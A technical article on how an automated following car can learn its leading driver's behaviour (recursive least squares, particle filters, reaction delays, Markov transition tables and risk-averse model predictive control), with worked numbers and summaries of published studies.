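Drivers change their behaviour when they are tired, late or approaching their exit, so recent readings are a better guide than old ones. With a forgetting factor $\lambda$, a reading $i$ steps old has weight $\lambda^i$. The weights add up to $1/(1-\lambda)$, which is the effective number of readings in memory.

With $\lambda = 0.995$, this is 200 readings, or 20 s at ten readings a second. A reading has half its weight left after 14 s, 37% after 20 s and 5% after a minute. Behind the driver from the first section who brakes every half minute, the last braking event would still have at least 22% of its weight. Behind the steady driver, who brakes once in ten minutes, each event would have almost no weight left by the time of the next. Mahbub and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ in their simulation, which lasted only until the vehicles stopped at a red light.

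Forgetting is a problem when no new information replaces the old. If both vehicles ahead hold a constant speed, $\phi$ barely changes and the new readings provide almost no information about the gains. The estimator keeps discounting old readings, so the corresponding part of $P$ grows by a factor of $1/\lambda$ at every step. At $\lambda = 0.995$, it is 20 times larger after a minute. A small measurement error can then cause a large jump in the estimates. *SIFt-RLS* (2024) calls this covariance windup.

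The condition that prevents it is persistent excitation. According to the definition in *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting* (2020), there must be a window length $N$ and positive numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ such that, for every starting point $j$,

$$\alpha I \le \sum_{i=j}^{j+N} \phi_i \phi_i^T \le \beta I$$

The lower limit means every window must contain enough variation to determine all the coefficients. Ordinary motorway driving can lack this variation for minutes at a time. An easy remedy is to set $\lambda$ to 1 while the speeds are steady and lower it again when they start to change. More refined methods discount old information only in the directions where new readings can replace it.

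The estimator can also discount old data at a different rate for each parameter. Vahidi, Stefanopoulou and Peng (2004), in *Recursive Least Squares With Forgetting for Online Estimation of Vehicle Mass*, used separate forgetting factors for the mass of a heavy vehicle, which is constant for long periods, and the slope of the road, which changes more often. A follower could similarly discount old data slowly for the leader's gains, which it can rarely estimate, and faster for the time gap.

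### Comparing candidate drivers with a particle filter

The IDM is not linear in its parameters, so this kind of regression can't fit it, but a particle filter can do so by trial and error. Each particle is a candidate set of IDM parameters, and the filter gives more weight to the particles whose predictions best match what the leader does.

People do not respond identically each time, so the filter needs a version of the IDM with some randomness. In the stochastic IDM, the acceleration is the normal IDM value plus a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. The filter repeats three steps:

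1. Each candidate predicts the leader's acceleration from its speed, gap and closing speed.
2. The filter weights each candidate by how probable the observed acceleration would be if that candidate were driving.
3. It draws a new set of candidates in proportion to the weights. Good candidates appear several times and poor ones tend to disappear.

The leader from the first section is doing 30 m/s, 70 m behind a lorry doing 28 m/s. The typical driver would slow at 0.64 m/s², and the late braker at 0.16 m/s². The follower starts with 500 copies of each and observes the leader slowing at 0.25 m/s². If $\sigma$ is 0.3 m/s², that deceleration is 2.2 times as probable for the late braker as for the typical driver, so the new set contains about 690 late brakers and 310 typical drivers.

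The filter can become overconfident if it repeats this update ten times a second. After ten identical readings, the odds in favour of the late braker are about 3,000 to 1, even though the leader has made only one decision. A driver who is braking a little less than usual will probably still be doing so a tenth of a second later, so the readings are not independent. Updating once a second, or giving each reading less weight, would be more cautious.

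Bhattacharyya, Senanayake and colleagues (2020), in *Online Parameter Estimation for Human Driver Behavior Prediction*, tested a particle filter on recorded traffic. They estimated only two parameters for each driver, the desired speed and the randomness $\sigma$, and kept the others at default values. Their filter weighted candidate parameter values by how well they predicted the vehicle's next position. It made small random changes to the best 20% to stop the candidates from becoming too similar.

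The recordings came from the congested US Highway 101 and from German motorways with freer traffic. The researchers randomly picked 15 scenes of 20 vehicles from each source, simulated the vehicles for five seconds and compared the results with the recordings. The table gives the root-mean-square position error after five seconds and the number of collisions in the simulations.

| Method | Error, US 101 | Error, German motorways | Collisions, US 101 | Collisions, German motorways |
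|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM with particle filter | 5.90 m | 8.02 m | 0 | 0 |
| Constant speed | 6.24 m | 2.42 m | 113 | 0 |
| IDM fitted offline, same values for all | 7.34 m | 35.13 m | 0 | 0 |
| Neural network trained to imitate drivers | 10.42 m | 13.63 m | 53 | 15 |
| Constant acceleration of 1 m/s² | 12.64 m | 11.01 m | 119 | 27 |
| IDM with default values | 27.78 m | 18.30 m | 0 | 0 |

Fitting the IDM to each driver worked much better than using the same values for everyone. The offline fit had a desired speed of 17.8 m/s (64 km/h), which is far too slow for a German motorway. However, the particle filter was barely better than assuming constant speed on US 101, and its error was more than three times as large on the German motorways. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that the default time gap and minimum gap may be the cause. Drivers in free-flowing traffic also change speed very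 little in five seconds, so assuming constant speed is hard to improve on.

The paper does not describe any driving held out for testing, so the errors may partly reflect how well the model reproduces driving it was fitted to. There were no collisions because the IDM avoids them by design, and the default version had none either. Filtering five seconds of driving for 20 vehicles took 30 s on an eight-core processor, an average of 1.5 s per vehicle, so a follower with one leader could probably run the filter in real time.

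The same group extended the method to merging traffic in *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Data-Driven Approach to Driver Modeling through Particle Filtering* (2021). They added a cooperation parameter, which ranges from 0 for a driver who ignores merging vehicles to 1 for one who slows to let them in. Cooperation matters to a follower because a cooperative leader may brake for a vehicle that is not yet in the lane.

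The merging data covered 87 vehicles in 15 scenes averaging 50 s. The particle filter had the lowest position error of the four methods tested. Its simulations had no collisions, while those using a least-squares fit of the IDM had some. In a separate test, 21 people tried to tell videos of real merging from simulated ones and were right about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In this version, the filter pools the candidates from all drivers and uses them as the starting point for another round. The result describes a population of drivers rather than one person, and is useful for simulating traffic. A follower could also use it as a first guess about a new leader.

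### Estimating the reaction delay

The models so far assume that the leader reacts instantly. Ge and Orosz (2018), in *Connected cruise control among human-driven vehicles*, added a reaction delay $r$ to the linear law, so that the driver's acceleration depends on the situation $r$ seconds earlier:

$$\dot v(t) = k_1\left[s(t-r) - \tau v(t-r)\right] + k_2\left[u(t-r) - v(t-r)\right]$$

Regression cannot estimate the delay $r$ directly, because $r$ shifts the data in time instead of multiplying them. Ge and Orosz therefore tried every delay from 0.2 to 2 s in steps of 0.1 s. For each one, they fitted the other parameters by least squares to the last 15 s of data, and they kept the delay with the smallest error. The 19 fits are quick enough for the whole search to run in real time.

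The test of the method used four cars driving in a line on a single-lane road. Each car sent its GPS position and speed by radio ten times a second. More than 10,000 estimates for each of the two middle drivers gave average delays of 1.16 and 0.89 s. All the parameters drifted during a run, and the ranges for the two drivers overlapped considerably.

Ge and Orosz then designed a controller for the last car, using the data from all three cars ahead. Braking by the front car takes about 2 s to pass through the two drivers behind it, while the radio message arrives almost at once. They replayed the recorded traffic in a simulation with the controller in place of the last human driver. The controller never braked harder than 1.5 m/s² and avoided a near-collision the human driver had in the recording.

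The controller used the same parameters for both middle drivers ($k_1 = 0.12$ s⁻², $k_2 = 0.4$ s⁻¹ and a time gap of 1.67 s) and a single distribution for their reaction delays. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of seeing several cars ahead and knowing roughly how people drive, but not any extra benefit from learning how each person drives.

A follower using its own sensors must also avoid adding to the delay it is measuring. If it smooths the leader's acceleration with a lag of half a second but uses unsmoothed gaps, the driver's reaction will seem half a second slower than it is. Smoothing all the data in the same way avoids this. *Online parameter estimation of adaptive cruise control models* extends recursive least squares to models with sensor delays and slow actuators, and tests the method on a 2019 car with adaptive cruise control.

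*Learning human driver dynamics from experiments* (Szaksz, Ji and colleagues, 2026) replaced the linear law with a small neural network that has two layers of five neurons. The network calculates a driver's acceleration from the delayed speed, gap and relative speed. Training adjusts its 55 weights and the delay together, so the method does not have to try each delay in turn.

In the experiments, an automated car drove ahead of two human drivers on a straight road. It received the last car's position and speed by radio and responded as if that car were in front of it. A disturbance could therefore travel around the three cars repeatedly, as on a circular track. The networks learned delays of 1.16 and 0.92 s for the two drivers and showed that the second was more cautious.

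In the road tests, small disturbances died out, but larger ones could turn into lasting waves of braking and acceleration. The networks reproduced this in simulation after Szaksz and colleagues raised both delays to 1.5 s, which is good evidence that they captured the general behavior of the traffic, though not its exact timing. The researchers trained the networks after the drive, on data from the whole experiment. A car that has just started following a leader has much less data, so it would probably do better with a network trained beforehand on many drivers, adjusting only one or two parameters, such as the delay.

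### Why steady driving reveals so little

Drivers with different gains behave identically in steady traffic. When the leader is at its preferred time gap and matches the speed of the vehicle ahead of it, both brackets in the linear law are zero, so its acceleration is zero whatever the gains are. Wang, Delle Monache and Work (2021) prove in *Identifiability of car-following dynamics* that neither gain can be identified in this case, even from perfect measurements. The time gap can still be identified, because it is the gap divided by the speed.

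Adding a standstill distance makes even the time gap ambiguous. A steady gap of 45 m at 30 m/s could mean a time gap of 1.5 s with no standstill distance, or 1.2 s plus 9 m. Distinguishing these requires data from the leader at another speed. In the IDM, the comfortable braking $b$ appears only in the term that contains the closing speed, so it has no effect when the closing speed is zero.

In theory, the linear model becomes identifiable as soon as the next vehicle starts to change speed. There are exceptions, though. Let $e = s - \tau v$ be the gap error. Under the linear law it changes at the rate

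$$\frac{de}{dt} = -k_1\tau e + (1 - k_2\tau)(u - v)$$

If $k_2$ equals $1/\tau$, the last term disappears. A driver who starts with no gap error then never develops one, however much the traffic speeds up and slows down, so $k_1$ has no effect. In one such case in the identifiability study, values of 1 and 0.001 s⁻² for $k_1$ produced the same motion. Drivers who are close to this condition are almost as hard to tell apart.

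Measurement error makes the problem more general. The study searched for the pairs of parameter sets that differed most while producing nearly the same gaps over a given drive. With perfect data, the possible IDM parameter sets were close together. Very different sets became possible as the permitted mean squared error rose towards 1 m², and fits to real data typically leave an error of 1 to 2 m².

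An engineer can fix this by designing a test drive with plenty of speed changes, but a follower can't control the traffic in front of its leader and has to wait for those changes to happen. In the meantime, it should track each parameter's uncertainty, using $P$ or the spread of the particles, and keep the uncertain estimates close to the values for a typical driver.

### Why a good fit can mispredict hard braking

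A model that fits everyday driving well may still be wrong in an emergency. The table compares two models of the same leader at 30 m/s. The first is the IDM with typical parameter values, and the second is a linear law with $k_1 = 0.0059$ s⁻² and $k_2 = 0.136$ s⁻¹, chosen to match the IDM for small changes around its steady gap.

| Situation | Linear law | IDM |
|---|---|---|
| Steady speed, gap of 85.3 m | 0 | 0 |
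| Closing at 1 m/s, gap of 84 m | −0.14 m/s² | −0.17 m/s² |
| Closing at 10 m/s, gap of 60 m | −1.5 m/s² | −6.8 m/s² |

In the gentle case, the models differ by 0.03 m/s², well below the 0.1 m/s² error in a typical acceleration estimate, so the follower could not tell which model was better. In the severe case, one model predicts light braking and the other an emergency stop. This difference comes entirely from the shape of each formula, and nothing the leader has done so far supports either prediction.

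Collecting more ordinary driving data helps only slowly because hard braking is rare. *Kinematic Discriminants of Deceleration Behavior Modes in Car-Following* (2026) examined about 1.06 million car-following observations from 2,932 vehicles on US roads. It found 492 events in which a vehicle slowed by at least 0.5 m/s² for one second, and classed 4.9% of them as hard braking. Only 17 events lasted two seconds, and three lasted four. These numbers depend on strict quality filters, which removed about 91% of the raw data. Still, with so few events among nearly 3,000 vehicles, a follower is unlikely to observe sustained hard braking by its own leader before it has to respond to it.

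Neural networks have the same limitation. Szaksz and colleagues plotted which combinations of gap and relative speed occurred in their experiments, and outside that region their networks can only extrapolate. They also removed the moments when the last driver braked on purpose, because that driver was not responding to the car in front. This was right for learning how people follow, but it left the networks with no training data on drivers who brake for other reasons.

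Most driver models also leave out lapses of attention. *Evaluating Parametric Car-Following Models in Naturalistic Congestion* (2025) found that large differences between models and real drivers in congestion were associated with anticipation and distraction. A driver who anticipates trouble slows earlier than the model predicts, while a distracted driver reacts late and then has to brake harder.

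Many driver models rule out crashes, as *From Behavioral Psychology to Acceleration Modeling* (2014) points out, but real drivers do crash. A leader that hits the vehicle ahead can stop far more suddenly than its brakes would allow. The follower can reasonably use a fitted model to predict the leader's ordinary speed changes over the next few seconds, but it should not rely on that model for the leader's worst-case deceleration.

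### When the leader changes

Forgetting suits a driver whose habits change gradually, but it is too slow when a different driver becomes the leader. With $\lambda = 0.995$, the previous leader's data still make up 37% of the total weight 20 s after the change. With $\lambda = 1$, nothing is forgotten, so after ten minutes behind each driver, half of the data would still describe the previous one. A particle filter has a similar problem, because resampling may already have removed every candidate that resembles the new driver.

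The follower should therefore reset its estimates as soon as it detects a new leader. With recursive least squares, it returns the coefficients to typical values and makes $P$ large enough to cover the normal range of drivers. With a particle filter, it draws a fresh set of candidates from the whole population. Until the new estimates settle, it can follow like an ordinary ACC car. Ge and Orosz needed 15 s of data for their first estimate, but a reliable estimate could take much longer in steady traffic.

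What the follower should keep depends on how the change happened:

- **The leader leaves the lane.** The next vehicle becomes the leader. The follower may already have recorded some of its accelerations, but probably not what its driver was reacting to. If every vehicle ahead transmits its position and speed, the follower can fit a model to each driver in advance. Mahbub and colleagues then only need to remove the departing vehicle from the list.
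- **Another vehicle cuts in behind the leader.** The follower should store the old estimates for a minute or two, in case the new vehicle moves on and the previous leader is in front again.
- **A vehicle cuts in ahead of the leader.** The leader is the same, so its parameters still apply, but its gap has suddenly become shorter. Many drivers tolerate a short gap for a few seconds and let it grow gradually, whereas the basic IDM brakes sharply. The follower should leave those seconds out of the fit, or it may conclude that the driver prefers a much smaller time gap.

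## Learning how often the leader brakes and planning for it

A follower can also learn about its leader by sorting the leader's behaviour into a few modes, such as accelerating, coasting and braking hard, and counting how often each mode follows another. This gives a table of probabilities instead of a formula for the driver. Unlike fitting the IDM, building the table does not require measurements of the vehicle ahead of the leader, but the table cannot separate the driver's habits from the effects of traffic.

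### A transition table

Suppose the follower classifies the leader's acceleration every half second. It uses four modes: accelerating (A) above 0.5 m/s², coasting or steady speed (C) between −1 and 0.5 m/s², light braking (L) between −3 and −1 m/s², and hard braking (H) below −3 m/s². Ten seconds of driving might give these 21 readings:

A A C C L L H L C C A A A C C L C C A A A

There are 20 transitions between successive readings. The table counts them, with the estimated probabilities in brackets.

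| Mode now | Next: A | Next: C | Next: L | Next: H | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating (A) | 5 (0.71) | 2 (0.29) | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Coasting (C) | 2 (0.25) | 4 (0.50) | 2 (0.25) | 0 | 8 |
| Light braking (L) | 0 | 2 (0.50) | 1 (0.25) | 1 (0.25) | 4 |
| Hard braking (H) | 0 | 0 | 1 (1.00) | 0 | 1 |

In symbols, the estimated probability of going from mode $j$ to mode $i$ is

$$\hat P_{j,i} = \frac{n_{j,i}}{n_j}$$

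where $n_{j,i}$ is the number of transitions from $j$ to $i$, and $n_j$ is the total number of transitions from $j$. If the follower has seen no transitions from a mode, it can give all $M$ possible next modes the same probability, $1/M$.

This model is a Markov chain, so the next mode depends only on the present one. The follower can combine the probabilities to predict further ahead. According to the table, a coasting leader has a 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 6% chance of braking lightly and then braking hard one second from now.

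Ten seconds is far too short a record to estimate these probabilities reliably, and the zeros are the most dangerous entries. The table gives a zero probability of this driver going straight from coasting to hard braking, based on only eight observed transitions from coasting. The probability of 1 in the bottom row is based on a single transition.

### Planning with the probabilities

Model predictive control (MPC) can use such a table. The controller plans the follower's accelerations for the next few seconds, applies the first one, and replans from new measurements. Stochastic MPC also accounts for the probability of each possible future.

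Early work applied this idea to the driver of the controlled car. Bichi, Ripaccioli and colleagues (2010), in *Stochastic model predictive control with driver behavior learning for improved powertrain control*, treated the powertrain as predictable and the driver as random. Di Cairano, Bernardini and colleagues (2014), in *Stochastic MPC With Learning for Driver-Predictive Vehicle Control*, used a Markov chain of the driver's behaviour, learned on board, to manage energy in a hybrid car. Moser, Schmied and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Spacing Adaptive Cruise Control Using Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, instead used short-term predictions of the motion of the vehicle in front to save fuel.

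A controller that treats estimated probabilities as exact will also favor plans that look good only because the estimates are wrong. If the table wrongly gives hard braking a probability of zero, the controller may choose to follow closely. Schuurmans, Katriniok and colleagues at KU Leuven in Belgium and at Ford addressed this problem in *Learning-Based Risk-Averse Model Predictive Control for Adaptive Cruise Control* (2020), for a follower that learns its leader's transition probabilities while driving.

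In their model, each mode $w$ has a number $c_w$ that determines the leader's acceleration:

$$a_L = \begin{cases} c_w & \text{if } c_w \ge 0 \\ c_w v_L & \text{if } c_w < 0 \end{cases}$$

Braking is therefore proportional to speed. With $c_w = -0.16$ s⁻¹, a leader at 30 m/s slows at 4.8 m/s², and one at 10 m/s slows at 1.6 m/s². The designer chooses the modes in advance, and the follower learns only the probabilities of switching between them.

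The controller arranges the possible futures in a scenario tree. With four modes and half-second steps, there are 4 branches after half a second, 16 after one second and 1,024 after 2.5 seconds. The controller plans an acceleration for every point in the tree, so the follower can brake on the branches where the leader brakes and keep its speed on the others. A single sequence of accelerations would have to suit all the branches.

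The controller looks for the plan with the lowest expected cost. With the study's settings, the cost of one step is

$$5\,(v_F - 30)^2 + 10\,a_F^2$$

The objective function assigns a penalty of 5 for driving 1 m/s below the target speed of 30 m/s and a penalty of 10 for accelerating or braking at 1 m/s². It does not depend on the gap, which appears only in the constraints.

### How wrong the table could be

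The follower needs to know which other probabilities are still plausible given its counts. An ambiguity set contains all of them. For each mode $j$, Schuurmans and colleagues include every probability distribution $p$ that is within a distance $r_j$ of the estimate:

$$\mathcal{A}_j = \left\{ p : \sum_{i=1}^{M} |p_i - \hat P_{j,i}| \le r_j \right\}$$

The distance is the sum of the differences between the two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if they are identical and 2 if they have no outcome in common, so a radius of 2 rules nothing out. The radius is

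$$r_j = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n_j}\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}} + \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{M-1}{n_j}} + 4\sqrt{M}\left(\frac{M-1}{n_j^3}\right)^{1/4}$$

*Safe Learning-Based Control of Stochastic Jump Linear Systems* (Schuurmans, Sopasakis and Patrinos, 2019) gives a set that contains the true transition probabilities with a confidence of at least $1-\alpha$. For four modes, 95% confidence and 100 transitions from a mode, the three terms in the set's radius are 0.24, 0.14 and 0.33, which gives a radius of 0.72.

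The probability that can move from one outcome to another is at most half the radius. If the leader has coasted for 100 transitions without going straight to hard braking, a radius of 0.72 still allows a 36% chance that it will do so in the next half second.

A later paper by two members of the group gives smaller radii. Schuurmans and Patrinos (2021), in *A General Framework for Learning-Based Distributionally Robust MPC of Markov Jump Systems*, use

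$$r_j = 2\sqrt{\frac{M\ln 2 - \ln\alpha}{2n_j}}$$

They also describe sets based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of distance that puts a tighter limit on the probability of outcomes the follower has never seen. The table shows each set's radius and the highest probability it allows for an unseen mode, at 95% confidence.

| Transitions from the mode | 2020 radius | Unseen mode, 2020 set | 2021 radius | Unseen mode, 2021 set | Unseen mode, KL set |
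|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.97 | 98% | 0.76 | 38% | 53% |
| 100 | 0.72 | 36% | 0.34 | 17% | 19% |
| 5,000 | 0.07 | 3.6% | 0.05 | 2.4% | 0.7% |

After 20 transitions, the 2020 set excludes almost nothing. After 5,000, it still allows a 3.6% chance of hard braking per half second, or about once every 14 s of coasting. If the follower only needed a limit on this one probability, the standard 95% bound for an event that has not happened in 5,000 trials would be 0.06%. The sets are much wider because they use a general formula that covers errors in all four probabilities.

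The 95% confidence level also applies to each set only at a single moment, but the follower updates its sets every half second. Schuurmans and Patrinos therefore reduce the permitted chance of error over time, for example as $\alpha_t = b(1+t)^{-q}$ with $q > 1$. If $b = 0.03$ and $q = 2$, the chances of error for one mode add up to less than 5% however long the drive lasts. This requires larger sets. Ten minutes into the drive, the 2021 radius after 100 transitions would be 0.64 instead of 0.34.

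### Planning for the worst plausible probabilities

The controller also limits the risk of a collision in its plan, using a measure called average value-at-risk. It takes the worst outcomes that together have a probability of $\delta$, and averages them. If $z$ is the gap with its sign reversed, the condition is

$$\text{AV@R}_\delta[z] = \mathbb{E}\left[z \mid z \ge q_\delta(z)\right] \le 0$$

where $q_\delta(z)$ is the value that $z$ exceeds with a probability of at most $\delta$. In other words, the average gap in the worst cases must not be negative. This implies that the probability of a collision is at most $\delta$, and it also takes account of how bad the collisions would be.

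Suppose that a plan leaves a gap of 20 m with a probability of 97%, 5 m with 2%, and −2 m, which means a collision, with 1%. For $\delta = 5\%$, the worst cases are all of the last two outcomes and two percentage points of the first. The average gap in these cases is

$$\frac{0.01 \times (-2) + 0.02 \times 5 + 0.02 \times 20}{0.05} = 9.6 \text{ m}$$

so the plan is acceptable if the probabilities are right.

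The risk-averse controller repeats this check with the least favourable probabilities in the ambiguity set. After 5,000 transitions, the 2020 radius allows 3.6 percentage points of probability to move from the 20 m outcome to the collision. The average gap in the worst 5% falls to −1.4 m, so the controller rejects the plan. The 2021 radius allows only 2.4 points to move, which leaves an average of 0.2 m, and the plan narrowly passes. The controller also calculates the expected cost with the probabilities least favourable to it, which may differ from those used in the check.

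The gap condition alone would be a weak guarantee. The study sets both $\alpha$ and $\delta$ to 0.05, so the next gap is positive with a probability of at least 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. This allows up to about a 10% chance of a collision every half second, which is unacceptably high. The main protection comes from a separate constraint that does not depend on the probabilities.

### Keeping a safe plan available

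A plan that covers only the next 1.5 or 2.5 s could end with the follower close behind the leader and going too fast to stop in time. Schuurmans and colleagues prevent this by requiring every branch of the plan to end in a terminal set, a set of gaps and speeds from which the follower can avoid a collision whatever modes the leader goes through.

They build the set backwards, starting from situations that are clearly safe. Suppose the leader's hardest braking mode has $c_w = -0.33$ s⁻¹ and the follower can brake at up to 4 m/s². At speeds up to 12.1 m/s, the follower can match that mode's ratio of braking to speed. If it does so and starts no faster than the leader, it will never be faster than the leader, so the gap cannot shrink.

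The next step adds every situation from which the follower can reach that first set in half a second, for all possible leader modes. Repeating this step enlarges the set, and the designer can stop after any round and still have a valid set. In one example, with the leader at 20 m/s, the set stopped growing after 12 rounds. The minimum gaps were then smaller than those from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a safe-distance formula, at every follower speed.

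For two cars at 30 m/s with the limits above, the minimum gap is about 35 m. If the leader brakes in its hardest mode and the follower brakes at 4 m/s² from the same moment, the gap shrinks for about 7 s, until the follower is no longer faster than the leader. By then the follower has traveled about 35 m farther than the leader.

The terminal set also ensures that once the controller has a plan, it can find one at every later step, a property called recursive feasibility. At each step, the follower can reuse the part of the old plan made for the leader's latest mode. That part ends in the terminal set, where there is always an acceleration that keeps the follower in the set for another half second. Adding this acceleration completes the new plan.

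The constraint applies to every branch, even those with an estimated probability of zero, so the required gap is the same for a calm driver as for an erratic one. Learning affects which speed and acceleration the controller chooses while keeping at least that gap. Schuurmans and colleagues deliberately rely on known physical limits for safety and use data to improve performance.

### Two simulations

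The study compared three controllers. The stochastic controller treats the estimated probabilities as exact. The robust controller allows for every possible set of probabilities and so learns nothing. The risk-averse controller uses the ambiguity sets.

The first simulation measured each controller's cost. Each controller drove 100 runs of 50 steps (25 s) from the same starting position and planned 2.5 s ahead. The researchers ran the test once with no earlier data and once after giving the controllers 5,000 samples from the same Markov chain.

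Without earlier data, the risk-averse controller's costs were indistinguishable from the robust controller's, and the stochastic controller achieved low costs more often than either. This is consistent with the radius formula, which still gives a radius of 1.1 at the end of a run even if all 50 transitions came from one mode. With 5,000 earlier samples, the risk-averse controller's costs were close to the stochastic controller's.

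At two samples a second, collecting 5,000 takes about 42 minutes, much longer than most cars spend behind one leader. The samples are also divided among the modes. The table gives the long-run share of time the simulated driver spends in each mode, calculated from the study's transition probabilities, and each mode's radius after 5,000 samples in total.

| Leader's acceleration at 30 m/s | Chance of staying in the mode | Share of time | Radius after 5,000 samples |
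|---|---|---|---|
| +1.1 m/s² | 92% | 78% | 0.08 |
| −0.6 m/s² | 50% | 11% | 0.25 |
| −4.8 m/s² | 21% | 5% | 0.41 |
| −9.9 m/s² | 36% | 6% | 0.38 |

On average, this leader enters the hardest braking mode every 14 s, and at 30 m/s this mode is about as hard as a car can brake on a dry road. A normal driver would provide far fewer examples of braking. At the average rate in the Michigan recordings, ten minutes would include only 54 half-second samples. Even if the follower put all of them in a single braking mode, the radius for that mode would be 1.05.

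The second simulation tested an emergency with a different driver, whose hardest braking mode halves the car's speed every half second. In each of 100 runs of 200 steps, the researchers forced the leader into this mode at one fixed step. They counted the runs in which each controller failed to find a plan that met all its constraints.

With minimal earlier data, the stochastic controller failed to find a plan in 38% of the runs. This share fell as the data increased and reached zero with 5,000 samples. The risk-averse and robust controllers always found a plan. Failing to find a plan does not necessarily mean a crash, since a real car could still brake as hard as possible, but the controller no longer has a plan known to be safe.

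A likely reason for the failures is that the stochastic controller's training data contained no transitions from steady speed to the hardest mode. At steady speed, this driver makes that transition with a probability of 0.001 per step. A sample of 1,000 transitions from steady speed has a 37% chance of including none to the hardest mode, in which case the estimated probability is zero. With 5,000 transitions, the chance falls to 0.7%.

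The problem is much worse for real drivers. The simulated driver enters the emergency mode about once every 900 samples, or every seven and a half minutes. A person who brakes that hard once in 100 hours of driving would provide one example in 720,000 samples. In this test, 5,000 samples were enough for the stochastic controller, but that many from such a driver would almost certainly include no emergency stop.

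The emergency mode is harsher than any real emergency. The leader would slow from 30 m/s to 15 m/s in half a second, a deceleration of 30 m/s², which is about three times what tyres can achieve on a dry road. At 30 m/s, a follower that can brake at 4 m/s² needs a gap of about 90 m to protect against this mode. A more realistic hardest mode would reduce the gap, but the designer would have to be sure that no leader could brake harder.

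Computing time also limits the method. In the first simulation, each plan took an average of 0.45 s to compute on a desktop processor, almost the whole half-second step. In the second, which used the study's default horizon of 1.5 s, it took 0.036 s. Each additional step multiplies the number of branches by four.

### What the guarantee assumes

The minimum gap depends on the limits the designer assumes for both vehicles. In the example of two cars at 30 m/s, the gap was 35 m because the follower could brake at 4 m/s². If worn brakes limit it to 3 m/s², the gap has to be 69 m. A follower that still used the 35 m figure could hit a leader that braked in its hardest mode, even if the follower had learned the transition probabilities exactly.

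The model also assumes that the follower measures the speeds, the gap and the leader's mode without error, and that its brakes respond immediately. In practice, an acceleration estimate can lag by half a second, which is a full step in this controller. At 30 m/s, a follower that starts braking half a second late needs a larger gap, and the terminal set would have to account for this.

The confidence levels hold only if the driver behaves like a Markov chain with fixed probabilities. A real driver's braking often depends on how long it has already lasted and on the traffic ahead, and it changes when the car leaves a motorway for a town. The follower could keep separate tables for motorways and towns, but each would contain less data. For drivers who do not fit the Markov assumption, Schuurmans and colleagues suggest building the sets with general statistical methods such as bootstrapping,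 which repeatedly resamples the record to see how much the estimates vary. Their formula for the radius would then no longer apply.

The proof that a plan always exists also requires that the ambiguity sets never grow. A larger set means stricter constraints, which the old plan might not meet. The algorithm therefore replaces a set only if the new one lies entirely inside the old one.

This rule prevents the follower from learning that a driver has become more erratic. Suppose it has seen 5,000 transitions from coasting, none of them to hard braking, so its set allows a hard-braking probability of up to 3.6%. The driver then brakes hard in 50 of the next 1,000 transitions. The new estimate is 50 in 6,000, or 0.8%, and the new set allows up to 4.1%. Because 4.1% is outside the old set, the algorithm keeps the old set. The leader now brakes hard after 5% of coasting readings, but the follower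 still plans for at most 3.6%.

The terminal set still protects the follower in this case because it covers the hardest braking mode regardless of its probability. But the stated confidence in the probabilities is wrong, and the plans may perform worse than necessary because the follower predicts too little braking. When a new leader appears, the follower must return to a large set, so this proof does not cover the change.

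Schuurmans and Patrinos later removed the shrinking condition. Their controller's state includes the counts and confidence levels as well as the speeds and the gap. When planning, the controller works out how each possible observation would change the ambiguity sets and requires the plan to remain valid with the changed sets. A feasible plan therefore exists at every step, even if the sets move or grow. The proof still assumes that the driver's transition probabilities never change.

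A practical follower could discard old data, for example by counting only the last ten minutes. It would then detect an increase in hard braking, but its ambiguity sets would always be fairly large. For rare modes, the sets would exclude almost nothing, so the controller would behave much like the robust one. This is reasonable when the follower has hardly ever measured hard braking by the leader.

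### Later work and real driving data

Schuurmans and colleagues left experiments with recorded driving to future work. Later studies extended the method to other manoeuvres. *Safe, Learning-Based MPC for Highway Driving under Lane-Change Uncertainty* (2022) uses the same kind of ambiguity set to learn how often a nearby driver changes lanes, and tests it in simulation. In *Interaction-aware Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Driving* (2022), Wang, Schuurmans and Patrinos estimate how cooperative an individual driver is during lane changes and merging.

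A transition table also leaves out the leader's reactions to the follower, although some drivers speed up or tap the brakes when another car gets too close. Börve, Murgovski and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Trajectory Planning with Learning-based Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control*, let the human's choice depend on the positions and speeds of both vehicles. They tested this in a simulated road crossing, where the human driver either brakes or drives on. The table compares their controller with a robust one and with one that is given the true probabilities.

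| Controller | Expected cost | Share of cases in which the automated vehicle crosses first | Share of cases that break the distance limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 188.6 | 1.7% | 0% |
| Learning, 1,000 samples | 45.3 | 50.0% | about 0% |
| Learning, 1 million samples | 30.5 | 50.3% | 0.1% |
| Learning, 1 billion samples | 24.4 | 55.9% | 1.2% |
| True probabilities known | 18.9 | 58.8% | 2.9% |

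The first 1,000 samples removed most of the extra cost. After that, the cost fell very slowly, and with a billion samples it was still 29% above the best possible. Börve and colleagues suggest that their bounds may be too cautious. No follower could collect even a million decisions from one driver, so most of the samples would have to come from many drivers, with only small adjustments for the individual.

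### Predicting speed with a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process can predict the leader's speed without sorting its behaviour into modes. It fits a smooth curve through recent speeds and extends it into the future, with uncertainty that usually grows the further ahead it predicts. In *Gaussian Process based Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (2021), Mosharafian, Razzaghpour and colleagues fit the curve to five speed readings from the last half second. Each car sends its fitted model to the car behind, which uses it to predict speeds when radio messages are late or missing.

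Half a second of data shows what the leader is doing now but almost nothing about the driver's habits. If the leader has been holding a steady speed, the prediction will be the same for a driver who brakes every half minute as for one who hardly ever brakes. Mosharafian and colleagues handle emergencies with a separate rule: if the gap falls too far below its desired value, the follower brakes as hard as it can. They tested the controller in simulation.

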